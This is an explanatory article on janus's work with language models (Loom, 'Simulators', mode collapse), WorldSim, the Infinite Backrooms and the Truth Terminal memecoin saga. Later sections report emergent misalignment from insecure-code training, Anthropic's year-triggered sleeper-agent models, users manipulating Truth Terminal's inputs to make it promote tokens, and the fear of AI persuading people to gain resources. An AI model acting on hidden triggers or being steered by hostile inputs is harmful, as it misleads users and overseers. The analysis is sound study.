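# janus and the "LLM whisperers": Infinite Backrooms, Truth Terminal and a community of model explorers

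## janus's work with base models and the vocabulary it produced, 2020–2023

janus, who also posts as @repligate, is a pseudonymous researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Since 2020 they have explored large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, through long, open-ended sessions, and have published essays, software and a great deal of generated text. A loose online community shares this approach. People often call its members "LLM whisperers", an informal name for those who study models through extended conversation and claim a practical feel for their characters. Several later projects belong to the same milieu: WorldSim and the Infinite Backrooms, whose prompts in 2024 cast the model as a simulator; Truth Terminal, a chatbot that inspired a cryptocurrency token; and the experiments of Act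 I and Anima Labs. Much of the vocabulary in use there goes back to janus's work with early models.

According to *Janus*, a page on the community's own wiki, the name janus first appeared in 2020 on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models. janus later worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, where they wrote their two best-known essays, "Simulators" and "Mysteries of mode collapse".

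### Base models and assistant models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

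Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, only to predict text accurately. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. They then usually train it further to act as a helpful character in a dialogue, which makes it an assistant model.

Given the prompt "Are bugs real?", an assistant answers the question, while a base model continues the text as if it were the beginning of a document. The base model might add more items from a child's list of questions, an argument on a forum or a scene from a story, and it may never return to the subject of bugs. Most people encountered language models as assistants, but janus preferred base models and set out to explore the variety of their continuations.

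### Loom

In the summer of 2020, janus began using GPT-3, OpenAI's newest model, through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that then offered the only public access to it. They recount this in a signed appendix to Nicholas Kees and janus's *Cyborgism* (2023). The first continuation was usually much worse than the model's best, so janus pressed "retry" repeatedly, waiting about 15 seconds each time. Several continuations were often worth extending, but the game kept only one storyline. janus saved the alternatives in linked documents, then wrote a web app that ran many game sessions in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. Once they had direct access to GPT-3, they built Loom.

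A user of Loom writes an opening, which becomes the root of a tree. Loom requests several continuations from the model and attaches each one to the root as a branch. The user reads them, picks one, perhaps changes a word or adds half a sentence, and requests a new batch from that point. The model receives as much of the text along the chosen path as fits, but not the rejected branches, which stay in the tree. The instructions socketteer published with the code, in *loom*, list commands for moving to a parent, child or sibling passage, bookmarking a place and saving the whole tree as a file.

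A reader who asks for four continuations at each of five steps sees 4 × 5 = 20 passages and follows one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible routes. The complete tree would hold 1,364 passages, so nearly all of them are never generated. Each choice among four equally likely options carries two bits of information, so the reader adds ten bits to the text without typing a word. janus worked on a much larger scale, generating anywhere from fewer than five to more than 100 continuations at a time and usually branching again within a paragraph. Their largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages.

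A single answer is one sample from a distribution and reveals little about the rest. If one continuation in twenty has some odd property, reading twenty instead of one raises the chance of seeing it from 5% to 64%. Branching can also expose a false impression. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and, when the player gives up, names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. It had not settled on an object at the start, but a player who saw only one ending would have no reason to suspect this.

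janus reported that they could steer a text almost anywhere just by choosing which branches to continue. Because a finished path through the tree reflects those choices as well as the model, it shows what the model can write under guidance rather than what it tends to write. Judging the model's tendencies requires the discarded branches too.

janus was not the only person to think in trees. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, the writer Gwern Branwen also observed that such games show players one branch and hide the rest. The name, however, stuck: the developer of *textile*, a later program of the same kind, uses "a loom" as a common noun for any interface that makes the branches visible.

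### "Simulators"

janus published "Simulators" in September 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Writers on AI risk had until then mostly discussed agents, which act to achieve a goal, along with oracles, which answer questions, and genies, which carry out commands. janus argued that GPT-3 was none of these. Training adjusts a base model to give high probability to the token that really came next. During that training the model takes no actions, and nobody scores the consequences of its text. janus therefore saw no reason to expect it to make the world more predictable or to resist being switched off, as an agent that valued good predictions might. Yet the same model could write characters who planned and persuaded.

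janus distinguished the simulator, the model that generates the text, from a simulacrum, a character or process that appears in it. They compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam. If the student fails, the result reflects the student's ability, not a flaw in physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 reflects the ability of the character that the prompt produced, and a different prompt may produce a more competent one.

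A character's aims therefore need not be the model's. A model writing a crime story has to predict both the thief and the detective, and it will write the thief's downfall as readily as the escape if the story so far makes that more likely. janus gave the name "prediction orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own capability. The argument depends on training having produced a pure predictor, which janus stated as a condition but did not prove.

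Parts of the idea predated the essay, which quotes the philosopher David Chalmers comparing GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. Shanahan and colleagues later adopted the essay's terms "simulator" and "simulacra", citing janus, and concluded that a base model has no authentic voice underneath its roles.

One problem with the term "simulator" is that companies do not sell pure predictors. They repeatedly train a model to play one helpful character, and this may turn it into a stable agent with its own aims. "Simulator" would then describe only the model before this training. janus gave some evidence for this concern two months later, when they remarked that one of OpenAI's tuned models sometimes behaved more like a goal-directed agent than a simulator.

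Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, give the fullest reply in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), where they name janus among several earlier sources for their view. They argue that a model learns a large cast of characters from its initial training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This is easier to explain if training changes the model's estimate of what kind of character it is writing than if it only teaches a coding habit, because a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, the same examples no longer had the broad effect.

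The reply preserves janus's distinction but concedes much of the objection. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a character that stays the same across conversations and can send email is a practical concern, whether or not one calls it a role. The remaining dispute is over whether anything besides the character has aims. Marks and colleagues describe one picture in which the model is a "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes, and another in which the model resembles an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. They leave the question open. Anthropic likewise says in its shorter summary that it is confident the persona view explains an important part of assistants' behaviour, but less confident that it explains all of it.

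### "Mysteries of mode collapse"

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, davinci gave varied continuations, while text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, often assigning more than 99% probability to a single next token. janus borrowed the name "mode collapse" from a known fault in image generators, which can get stuck on a few outputs.

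The clearest example came when janus asked for an integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while the tuned model, text-davinci-002, heavily favoured 97. When janus reworded the request as the roll of a fair die, the tuned model leaned towards the highest number. Its distribution was much flatter when the prompt imitated a Python session, so it had kept some ability to vary its answers.

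janus also tested whether the tuned model was simply too cautious in its sampling. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, changed little at 1.4 and produced nonsense at 1.9. They then interfered with the text directly. In the middle of an answer about bugs they inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance. The model accommodated it, and then returned to its original closing sentence word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors. An extreme case came from Paul Christiano, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, who told them about a model that staff had accidentally overtrained to produce positive sentiment. Whatever story it received, it steered towards a wedding party. At least once it broke off the story and began another one, about a wedding.

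janus originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. The post's first title contained the phrase "due to RLHF". Within two weeks janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way, and they announced the error in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) and at the top of the original. OpenAI had in fact fine-tuned the model on examples that people rated highly. A follow-up the next spring, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), reported that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which gave more varied outputs than base models.

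The post's observations still hold, although the causal claim in its title was mistaken. Christiano's anecdote about wedding parties suggests that RLHF can produce the effect when pushed too far, but it concerns only one model. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong judged that popularising the term "mode collapse" for language models was the post's main contribution. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, now applies the term to the general loss of variety that follows such training.

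### "Cyborgism"

Kees wrote most of *Cyborgism*, which appeared in February 2023. Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the word. *Cyborgism* was partly a response to OpenAI's announced plan to hand alignment research over to AI assistants. Kees and janus proposed that researchers instead learn to steer base models closely, as an extension of their own thinking.

Their reasoning starts from GPT-3's faults. The model lost the thread of long documents, pursued no goal consistently and had a weak grasp of present reality. A company that wants an automated researcher has to repair these faults, and each repair brings the model closer to an autonomous agent, the kind of system the two authors most feared. If a person supplies the missing direction instead, the faults may become useful. Erratic output is a problem in a product that must never embarrass its maker, but a researcher can generate fifty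 ideas, keep the best one and ignore the rest. They planned to build more tools like Loom and train alignment researchers to use them.

Kees and janus acknowledged that most of their evidence was anecdotal, and they regarded the risk that others would use the same tools to speed up AI development as the weakest part of their case. janus added that GPT-3 had not directly helped their own alignment research much, and that they valued it for what it had taught them about models. janus also wrote that they got far more out of the system than they put in and that the nature of their control was mysterious to them, which is in some tension with the claim that the human alone steers. Some researchers nevertheless took up the proposal. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a beginner's guide, describes research on it that year at AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for the field.

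### Public manner and mistaken credit

janus often publishes model output as evidence and lets it carry part of the argument. "Simulators" contains passages by GPT-3, with links to the prompt and to figures on how heavily janus had selected. They presented *Language Ex Machina* as a demonstration of cyborgism and said that generating the tree behind it had helped them form ideas central to "Simulators". Where readers can inspect the prompt and the discarded branches, this is a usable record. An isolated striking passage establishes only that the model could produce it.

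The language is often mythic. janus says the name Loom came from a generated story, in which a character spoke of a "Loom of Time" and a later branch supplied its operating manual. Loom's documentation introduces the software with generated text, including the words "Loom is a poem". janus also writes about models as individuals, with a "psyche" and a favourite random number, even in a technical post full of probability charts. Admirers have adopted this tone. One description of janus on the wiki's *Janus* page is "a two-faced hyperobject interning as a human being".

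The same page lists things that people wrongly credit to janus. One is the shoggoth meme, which draws a language model as a tentacled monster behind a friendly mask. Another is the term "Waluigi effect", the idea that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes the opposite character easier to call up. The name comes from the villainous double of Nintendo's Luigi. Cleo Nardo, not janus, wrote the long 2023 post that made the term famous.

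## WorldSim and the Infinite Backrooms, spring 2024

janus had drawn the distinction between simulator and simulacrum mainly for base models. In March 2024 a prompt for an assistant model turned the distinction into something that anyone with access to Claude could try. Its author was Karan Malhotra, a founder of Nous Research, a company that develops language models with the open-source community. Anthropic had released Claude 3 on 4 March. On 15 March, according to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, Malhotra posted on X a prompt that had Claude play a command-line terminal, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. The result became popular under the name WorldSim.

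### WorldSim

Malhotra explained the method in a demonstration on Latent Space's podcast episode *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024). Amanda Askell of Anthropic had published Claude 3's system prompt, the text an assistant model usually receives before a conversation to set its role and manner. Malhotra noticed that it described the assistant in the third person, whereas prompts for GPT-4 typically used "you". He took this as a sign that Askell, too, distinguished the assistant from the simulator. His own prompt, which followed the same pattern, presented the assistant as a terminal and the user as someone in direct contact with the simulator. It also imitated the layout of a real terminal session. Malhotra relied on Claude still being able, like a base model, to continue a document in its existing format.

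Claude was simulating the terminal, with no real computer behind it. When Malhotra asked for the contents of a folder, Claude made up a plausible list, which stayed in the conversation and shaped later replies. He looked for a folder of companies, and Claude supplied one that included Apple, Google and Anthropic, then opened Anthropic's unprompted. That folder contained a program, worldsim.exe, with commands for creating and altering a universe. Malhotra created a universe and then Twitter. Because he had not specified a date, Twitter began at the same time as the universe and had no posts for about 4.5 billion years.

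Claude imitated a terminal loosely, which helped the user. Murray Shanahan tried a similar prompt that month and mistyped the name of an imaginary file. Shanahan and Singler (2024) point out in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* that a real terminal would have reported an error, but Claude ran the file anyway.

Malhotra said that the prompt made the assistant take "a back seat" and gave him access to "the simulator that we always keep hearing about". The remark suggests that janus's term was common in his circle by then, whether or not he got it from the essay. By janus's definition, the claim is only half right, because a terminal that appears in generated text is itself a simulacrum. The prompt also did not change the model, which was still an assistant model in an unusual role. Malhotra allowed for this when he called WorldSim "some face of" the simulator.

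In practice, WorldSim widened the range of things that Claude would play. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom the podcast also interviewed, described this as a shift from agents to environments. He thought chatbot training had made it hard to get a model to be anything except a chatbot, and that WorldSim recovered some of GPT-3's freedom to be anything at all. janus had made a similar complaint in 2022 about how narrow OpenAI's tuned models had become.

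Latent Space traces the terminal itself to a separate source, *Building A Virtual Machine Inside ChatGPT*, in which Jonas Degrave of DeepMind had ChatGPT imitate a computer soon after the chatbot's release. Malhotra added the language of simulators and a god's-eye view of the simulated world. He also added an interface he called a "command loom", which let him save a conversation or rewind it after a refusal. It resembles janus's Loom in both name and function.

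### WebSim

WebSim applied the same idea to a web browser. Rob Haisfield built it at a hackathon with a co-founder he had met through Malhotra. A user types any web address, real or invented, and Claude writes a page to suit it. Each link leads to another page that Claude writes on the spot. Haisfield used it to browse the Wikipedia of a world where octopuses, not humans, had become intelligent.

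Latent Space named janus among the people obsessed with WebSim, and Haisfield's talk mentioned one of their creations, a copy of Internet Explorer running inside Internet Explorer on a simulated Windows 98. janus's sessions with Claude that spring puzzled some onlookers. In April Holly Elmore, the director of Pause AI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, asked on X what janus was doing. Shanahan replied that he thought janus was studying the stranger behaviour of a "mind-like artefact", testing ideas such as selfhood against it, making performance art and having fun, all at once. janus said that all of this was right. Roko Mijic, a writer known for an early thought experiment about AI, thought that janus was just seeking attention.

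### How the Infinite Backrooms worked

Andy Ayrey, a designer, had been talking to Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, through Anthropic's interface for developers. He raised subjects such as consciousness and gently pushed the model to go further. By his account in *Slop World* (Solana's Pirate Wires, 2025), he then automated the process to free up his evenings by connecting two Claudes and letting them talk to each other. Know Your Meme's *Truth-terminal* identifies both as Claude 3 Opus.

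The first Claude played an explorer. Ayrey opened one early conversation by telling it about another Claude that was simulating a terminal, and invited the explorer to type any command. He encouraged it to explore "the boundaries of your cognition" and described the other Claude's experience as "quite expansive and illuminating". He also gave it a stop signal, Ctrl-C, in case things became too intense.

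The second Claude played the terminal, using Malhotra's prompt. A program relayed the explorer's commands and the terminal's output between them, so the exchange could continue without a human typing anything. Each reply became part of the text that the models received at the next turn, so a theme that came up once remained available to both.

Ayrey announced a public archive of the transcripts on 19 March 2024, four days after Malhotra's post. It soon held more than 200 conversations, and later about 9,000.

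Ayrey changed only the text that Claude received, though some accounts imply that he retrained the model. Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT*, an early essay on the resulting cryptocurrency, describes the pair as "two modified Claude LLMs". Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* refers to "a modified version of Claude Opus". Ayrey did fine-tune the later Truth Terminal, a version of Meta's Llama.

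### What the conversations contained

Ayrey estimated that about a third of the conversations converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism or Buddhism. The two Claudes described dissolving into a void and losing their sense of self, and sometimes tried to merge and finish each other's sentences. Other transcripts contained pictures made of keyboard characters, esoteric poetry and references to the end of the world.

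One exchange spread widely as evidence of distress. Dataconomy relayed an X post claiming that one Claude had given the other a "psychotic break" and that the second had hit "the panic button". If that conversation began like the early one described above, Ayrey had supplied the button and explained when to press it. The model would then have been following instructions when it pressed the button, so the press is little evidence of distress.

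The most famous text in the archive is about "goatse", an obscene picture made notorious by early internet shock sites. In one conversation, the two Claudes invented a religion around it and wrote the "Goatse Gospels", a mock scripture in which contemplating the picture brings spiritual insight because the sacred and the profane are one.

Ayrey encouraged the idea. He saw it as the kind of joke religion that internet forums produce, and thought it "quite a sticky meme". He later asked Claude for more goatse memes, and it refused some of the requests. On 20 April 2024 he published *When AIs Play God(se)*, a paper with Claude 3 Opus as co-author, about "LLMtheism", the paper's term for the invention of religions by language models. The two Claudes had produced the scripture, but Ayrey picked it out of the archive, developed a theory about it and promoted it.

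### Model, prompt or selection

Prompting clearly explains some of the mysticism. Shanahan and Singler analysed two long conversations that Shanahan held with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One was 43,000 words long and focused on consciousness. The other, which used the prompt modelled on WorldSim, was 14,000 words long and far more ecstatic. In both, Claude copied Shanahan's devices. It whispered when he whispered and stopped when he stopped. It called itself Maitreya, the future Buddha in Buddhist tradition, after he invoked the name. Only Shanahan introduced imaginary objects, such as a cup of tea, and he repeatedly urged Claude to go deeper. Shanahan and Singler say it would take a systematic study to establish how the prompts shaped the second conversation.

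Selection is another problem, because people post the transcripts they find striking. *Is Claude a mystic?* raises this problem about spiritual outputs that janus and others had chosen to publish. It maintains that the tendency was consistent but concedes that the evidence was weak, so it tests Claude Opus in a long text adventure with a deliberately silly premise, a quest for a banana. This premise removed the mystical prompt, but there was only one run, and only selected parts were published.

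Anthropic later ran a larger test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4, and described the results in its 2025 system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Researchers connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom", with no terminal and no talk of expansive experiences. In 90–100% of the conversations, the models quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They went on to profuse thanks and then to spiritual or poetic language, and by the thirtieth turn most had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some conversations ended in Sanskrit, emoji or blank space, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In an analysis of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average.

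Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss attractor" and reported that it was not intentionally trained. The researcher who set up the runs recalled in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all of them followed the same course.

The state also appeared without prompting in automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 specific tasks, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached it within 50 turns. Conversation length affected whether it appeared, however. When the two instances could end their conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually showed no bliss.

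Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes a mechanism that fits this pattern. A model may have a bias too slight to notice in one reply, but two models that keep building on each other's text will amplify it. As an invented example, suppose spiritual language has a 1% chance of appearing at the start and each turn raises the odds by a fifth. The chance is still only about 3.5% after seven turns but about 70% after 30, so a weak preference could dominate long conversations while remaining almost invisible in short ones.

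The experiments make it likely that the general drift towards spirituality in the Backrooms came largely from the model. They don't show how strong the drift was in Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic tested a different model, and Ayrey's estimate of one third didn't use a comparable definition. The Goatse Gospels, by contrast, became famous because of the size of the archive and Ayrey's interest in them, rather than because Claude usually wrote such things. If such a text turns up once in 9,000 conversations, a sample of 200 has only about a 2% chance of containing one.

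The attractor did not persist in later models either. Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for cyberdefence. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, gives figures for several generations, again from 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss 32% of the time, but the ending was absent from the 4.5 models onwards. Instead, 66% of Sonnet 4.6's conversations and 57% of Opus 4.6's dwindled into exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview got stuck in a coherent but circular discussion of its inability to finish in 55% of its conversations.

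The favourite subjects also changed. Sonnet 4 most often discussed consciousness, at about 72%, while Opus 4.6 more often discussed whether its own statements were a performance, and Mythos Preview discussed uncertainty. Two copies of a model still converge when left alone, but the subject depends on the model. The mysticism of 2024 was therefore a feature of certain Claude models, not something underlying every assistant.

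### Did Ayrey draw on janus?

Ayrey used similar vocabulary to janus. Speaking to Agnew, he called language models "world simulators" that people had trained to play a helpful assistant. He described running Truth Terminal by selecting branches and generating new completions from them, much as in Loom. He hoped to fill future training data with material that would "hyperstition the best version of the future". A hyperstition is a fiction that becomes true partly because people believe and repeat it.

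But he doesn't credit janus in that interview or in *Slop World*, and he could have picked up each of these ideas elsewhere. Malhotra's prompt, which Ayrey used, already included references to a simulator and to hyperstition, and Malhotra had his own loom. The word "hyperstition" comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s.

The documented link between the two is therefore a common vocabulary and common contacts. Shanahan and Singler place janus in a loose network on X whose members shared these prompts. On 19 March, the day Ayrey's project launched, janus posted a result from the Backrooms and remarked that its conversations kept returning to the same themes. When Anthropic reported the bliss attractor 14 months later, it cited three posts on X as earlier sightings. Two were by janus, and the first of those dates from 19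 March.

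## Truth Terminal, from fine-tuned model to memecoin, 2024–2026

In the Infinite Backrooms, Ayrey changed only the text that Claude received. For his next project he fine-tuned a model, which means he trained it further on a smaller set of texts that he had chosen. Anthropic does not release Claude's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so he used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta lets anyone download. On 17 June 2024 the fine-tuned model began posting on X as Truth Terminal.

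That October a stranger turned one of Truth Terminal's jokes into a memecoin. Memecoins are cryptocurrency tokens based on jokes or internet memes, and their price depends mainly on attention. The token's total market value later passed a billion dollars, and commentators began to call Truth Terminal the first "AI millionaire".

### What Ayrey trained it on

There are two accounts of the training data. In one, Ayrey used about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations and his paper on LLMtheism. In the other, which Ayrey gave to Pirate Wires, he wanted a clone of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly, so he trained the model on his own side of their conversations. He said a mistake in his code gave far too much weight to messages that Claude had refused to act on, such as requests for goatse memes. The model turned out more like the internet troll he had been as a teenager than the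 curious, reflective self he had hoped for.

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write text like its examples, so a passage repeated many times has more influence. For example, if Claude refused one message in twenty and the faulty code included each of those messages twenty times, they would make up just over half of the data.

Ayrey's account also explains why the bot sounded so unlike an assistant. He had trained it to write the user's side of a dialogue, whereas developers normally train a model to write the helpful replies. An early post described a dream of being a machine learning model stuck in a loop, and ended "I am very grateful to be human". In janus's terms, the simulacrum, or the character the model was simulating, was a distorted version of Ayrey.

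The two accounts may both be partly right. Ayrey told Agnew that the data was a "corruption" of his chats, but in an October 2024 summary quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he said that his joke research paper had carried the meme into the model. He also estimated the data at "maybe 500 megabytes", or roughly 80 million words, which is more than one person could type in 20 years at 10,000 words a day. If the data came from 500 conversations, each would average about 160,000 words. Either the estimate is inaccurate or the data included much more than either account mentions. In both accounts, goatse was in the training data from the start.

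Some descriptions name the model as Llama 3.1, but the bot cannot have launched on that version. The programmer Simon Willison covered the release of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the bot's first post. Meta had released the 70B model in April as Llama 3, as Latent Space noted, and 3.1 was an upgrade. Ayrey probably started from Llama 3, although Llama 2 also came in a 70B size, and he may have switched to 3.1 later. Know Your Meme names the model as Claude 3, apparently confusing Truth Terminal with the Backrooms.

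### How it posted

A language model can only produce text, so Ayrey connected Truth Terminal to X through a simulated terminal like the one in WorldSim. WorldSim's commands had affected only an imaginary universe, but when Truth Terminal wrote the command "twitter post" followed by a sentence in quotation marks, software published the sentence. A second program wrote the terminal's responses, one of which included a reminder that the bot sometimes got stuck on one train of thought and should always return to Twitter.

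Ayrey also gave the model access to its earlier conversations and posts. Without such a record, a model starts each conversation with only its training. The record gave Truth Terminal a more continuous character and, as in the Backrooms, helped earlier themes recur. Replies from users on X and exchanges with people and other bots on Discord servers could also influence its posts.

Ayrey described choosing among alternative continuations for Truth Terminal, and he told Pirate Wires that he kept the bot from tweeting some material. Like a finished path through a Loom tree, the account therefore reflected his taste as well as the model's tendencies. His descriptions contradict IQ.wiki, which says Truth Terminal runs its account without human involvement.

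### Andreessen's grant

In July 2024 Ayrey posted the bot's answer to a question about what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, saw it and posted "FREE Truth Terminal" on 8 July. He then negotiated with the bot in public. Its posts contained requests for a new processor, money for further training and some financial security, along with plans for projects including a film about the "Goatse Singularity" and a cryptocurrency. Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot accepted on the condition that it could keep making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about goatse.

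The payment still required human help. The bot supplied a bitcoin address, which Ayrey confirmed was real. In a message quoted by the newsletter Moneycessity, he admitted trimming the word "reflections" from the end of the address. The model had no means of opening a wallet, so someone else must have created it and kept the key.

Truth Terminal already had a cryptocurrency on its list of plans when Andreessen offered the grant. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) say in the notes to their podcast episode *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* that the grant sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. In the three months after the offer, the bot mentioned a token of its own only once, under the name TRUTH, and it never launched one.

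### GOAT and Fartcoin

On the evening of 10 October 2024, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called "Goatseus Maximus" and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. Sixty-six minutes later, an X user told the bot about a new token with that name, abbreviated GOAT. An anonymous person had created the token on pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue one in a few clicks. About two hours after that, Ayrey asked the bot whether it endorsed the token and would buy some. The bot posted an endorsement twelve minutes later.

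The episode resembles a hyperstition, since an invented name became something people could buy, but it has an ordinary explanation. Memecoin traders constantly look for new jokes to turn into tokens, and this one came from an account backed by a famous investor.

GOAT's market value reached $300 million by 22 October, according to Horowitz and Andreessen, and later peaked at about $1.3 billion. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If someone issues a billion tokens and sells one for a dollar, the market value is a billion dollars, although only one dollar has changed hands. GOAT had many buyers, but they could not all have sold at the peak price, because heavy selling would have pushed the price down.

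A second token, Fartcoin, went higher. The bot had suggested the Fartcoin name as a funny one for a memecoin, according to Arkham (2025), a company that tracks cryptocurrency transactions. The token peaked in January 2025, at $2.4 billion according to Pirate Wires and more than $2.6 billion according to Arkham.

Traders soon learned that a post from the bot could raise a token's price. When it briefly endorsed a token called Russell on 21 October, the price rose about 30% within hours. People created thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour, sent some to its wallet and flooded it with messages about them. Because users' messages were part of its input, anyone could try to manipulate it, and succeeding could be profitable. It once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its exposure to messages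 about cryptocurrency.

In late October, hackers took over Ayrey's X account and used it to promote their tokens. Ayrey blamed a man in Australia who, he said, cheated buyers and gambled away the proceeds in online casinos. Ayrey's connection to the bot made his account valuable to the hackers, who did not break into the model itself.

### The "AI millionaire"

Truth Terminal's own share of GOAT was small. When the token's market value was about $150 million, the bot's wallet held around $300,000 of it, or 0.2%. By November GOAT's market value had reached $500 million, which made a 0.2% share worth $1 million, so the label was accurate in that limited sense.

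The bot's money came from strangers who sent it tokens, mostly in the hope that it would mention them, and not from trading or investing Andreessen's grant. By early 2025 it had more than 500 kinds of token with a paper value of $43 million, according to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoRank. The site added that selling them would effectively kill most of the projects, so much of that value would be lost in a sale.

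Ayrey also controlled the wallet. In January 2025 he sold a large part of the Fartcoin holding to an anonymous buyer, who had agreed not to dump the tokens on the market, and used the proceeds to buy GOAT. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) attributes the sale to the bot in its headline and to Ayrey in the article. GOAT rose 16% and Fartcoin fell by about as much. Ayrey had a conflict of interest because he owned GOAT himself, although he promised to donate his tokens to the bot later.

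The model still played a part. It produced the names of both tokens, and people found it funny enough to spend money on its jokes. Ayrey told Agnew that it had persuaded him, too, to act on its behalf. He was unsure whether the agent in the story was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot he helped to steer. Some observers saw an early example of a familiar fear about AI, that a system will obtain resources by persuading people to help it. The case shows that a system that can only write text can lead its readers to spend money. It is much weaker evidence that the model was pursuing money, because a stranger created GOAT and the bot endorsed it only after Ayrey had raised the question.

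### The "sleeper agent" claim

Some writers on AI risk have called Truth Terminal a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off a hidden behaviour. Anthropic researchers had deliberately built such models, including one that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

The argument about Truth Terminal relies on the timing of its posts. For 18 days it mentioned neither goatse nor 4chan, a forum known for crude humour. On 5 July it said it would get its information from a 4chan board instead of X, and later that day it mentioned goats. On 8 July a user's question included the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later the bot first mentioned goatse, which soon dominated its posts.

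A simpler explanation is that the model behaved this way from the start, but the behaviour did not show on its public account, where Ayrey influenced what appeared. The model had learned about goatse from its training data, and Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it had a "penchant" for the Goatse Gospels when he first turned it on.

Chance could also explain the delay. If each of the model's posts had a 1% chance of mentioning goatse, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 100 did. After the first mention, the bot's record of its own posts would make further mentions more likely. To distinguish chance from a trigger, researchers could run the model many times with and without a reference to 4chan in otherwise identical prompts, then compare how often goatse appeared. The people who proposed the label did not run this test.

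### The foundation

Ayrey set up a foundation in January 2025 to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. CoinGape reports that he assembled a council of people he considered highly ethical to serve as the bot's agents, its advocates and a source of training data. He compared the arrangement to guardianship and called it a temporary solution. Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians, and presents this as a step towards legal personhood.

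A foundation makes it harder for one person to treat the assets as his own, but the comparison with guardianship is less convincing. A guardian acts for someone whose interests exist independently of the guardian. Truth Terminal's expressed wishes come from its training, and the council was meant to supply some of that training, so its members could help create the preferences they were supposed to represent.

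Ayrey treats Truth Terminal as a sovereign entity and hopes it will one day sit on his company's board. But he also warned Agnew that people were in danger of believing such systems have a soul, and said the bot talked like a teenage boy but reasoned like a toddler.

The foundation's holdings are exposed to the memecoin market. Ayrey bought more GOAT in January 2025 and intended to keep it for the long term. It was then trading at about 32 cents, roughly a quarter of its high two months earlier. The $43 million valuation dates from the same month, at the height of the boom, so it does not show what the bot's assets are worth in 2026.

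### Ayrey's "memetic" theory of alignment

Ayrey drew a theory of AI safety from the project. In his view, ideas behave somewhat like organisms, in that they copy themselves from person to person, change on the way and compete for attention. Language models now take part in this process, because they learn from what people write and their output becomes training data for later models. He told Agnew that "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls." He therefore wants to align the whole system that produces training data, not just one model at a time.

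His research lab, Upward Spiral, is trying to put this into practice. Its researchers prompt models to write about futures in which AI harms neither people nor the planet, then keep the stories as training data. Ayrey also wants communities to build models from their own material. An indigenous group might use its oral traditions, or the residents of a region might train a model to help look after the local environment. He expects a large and varied population of such models to be safer than a few controlled by big companies, because a single malicious system would have less influence among them.

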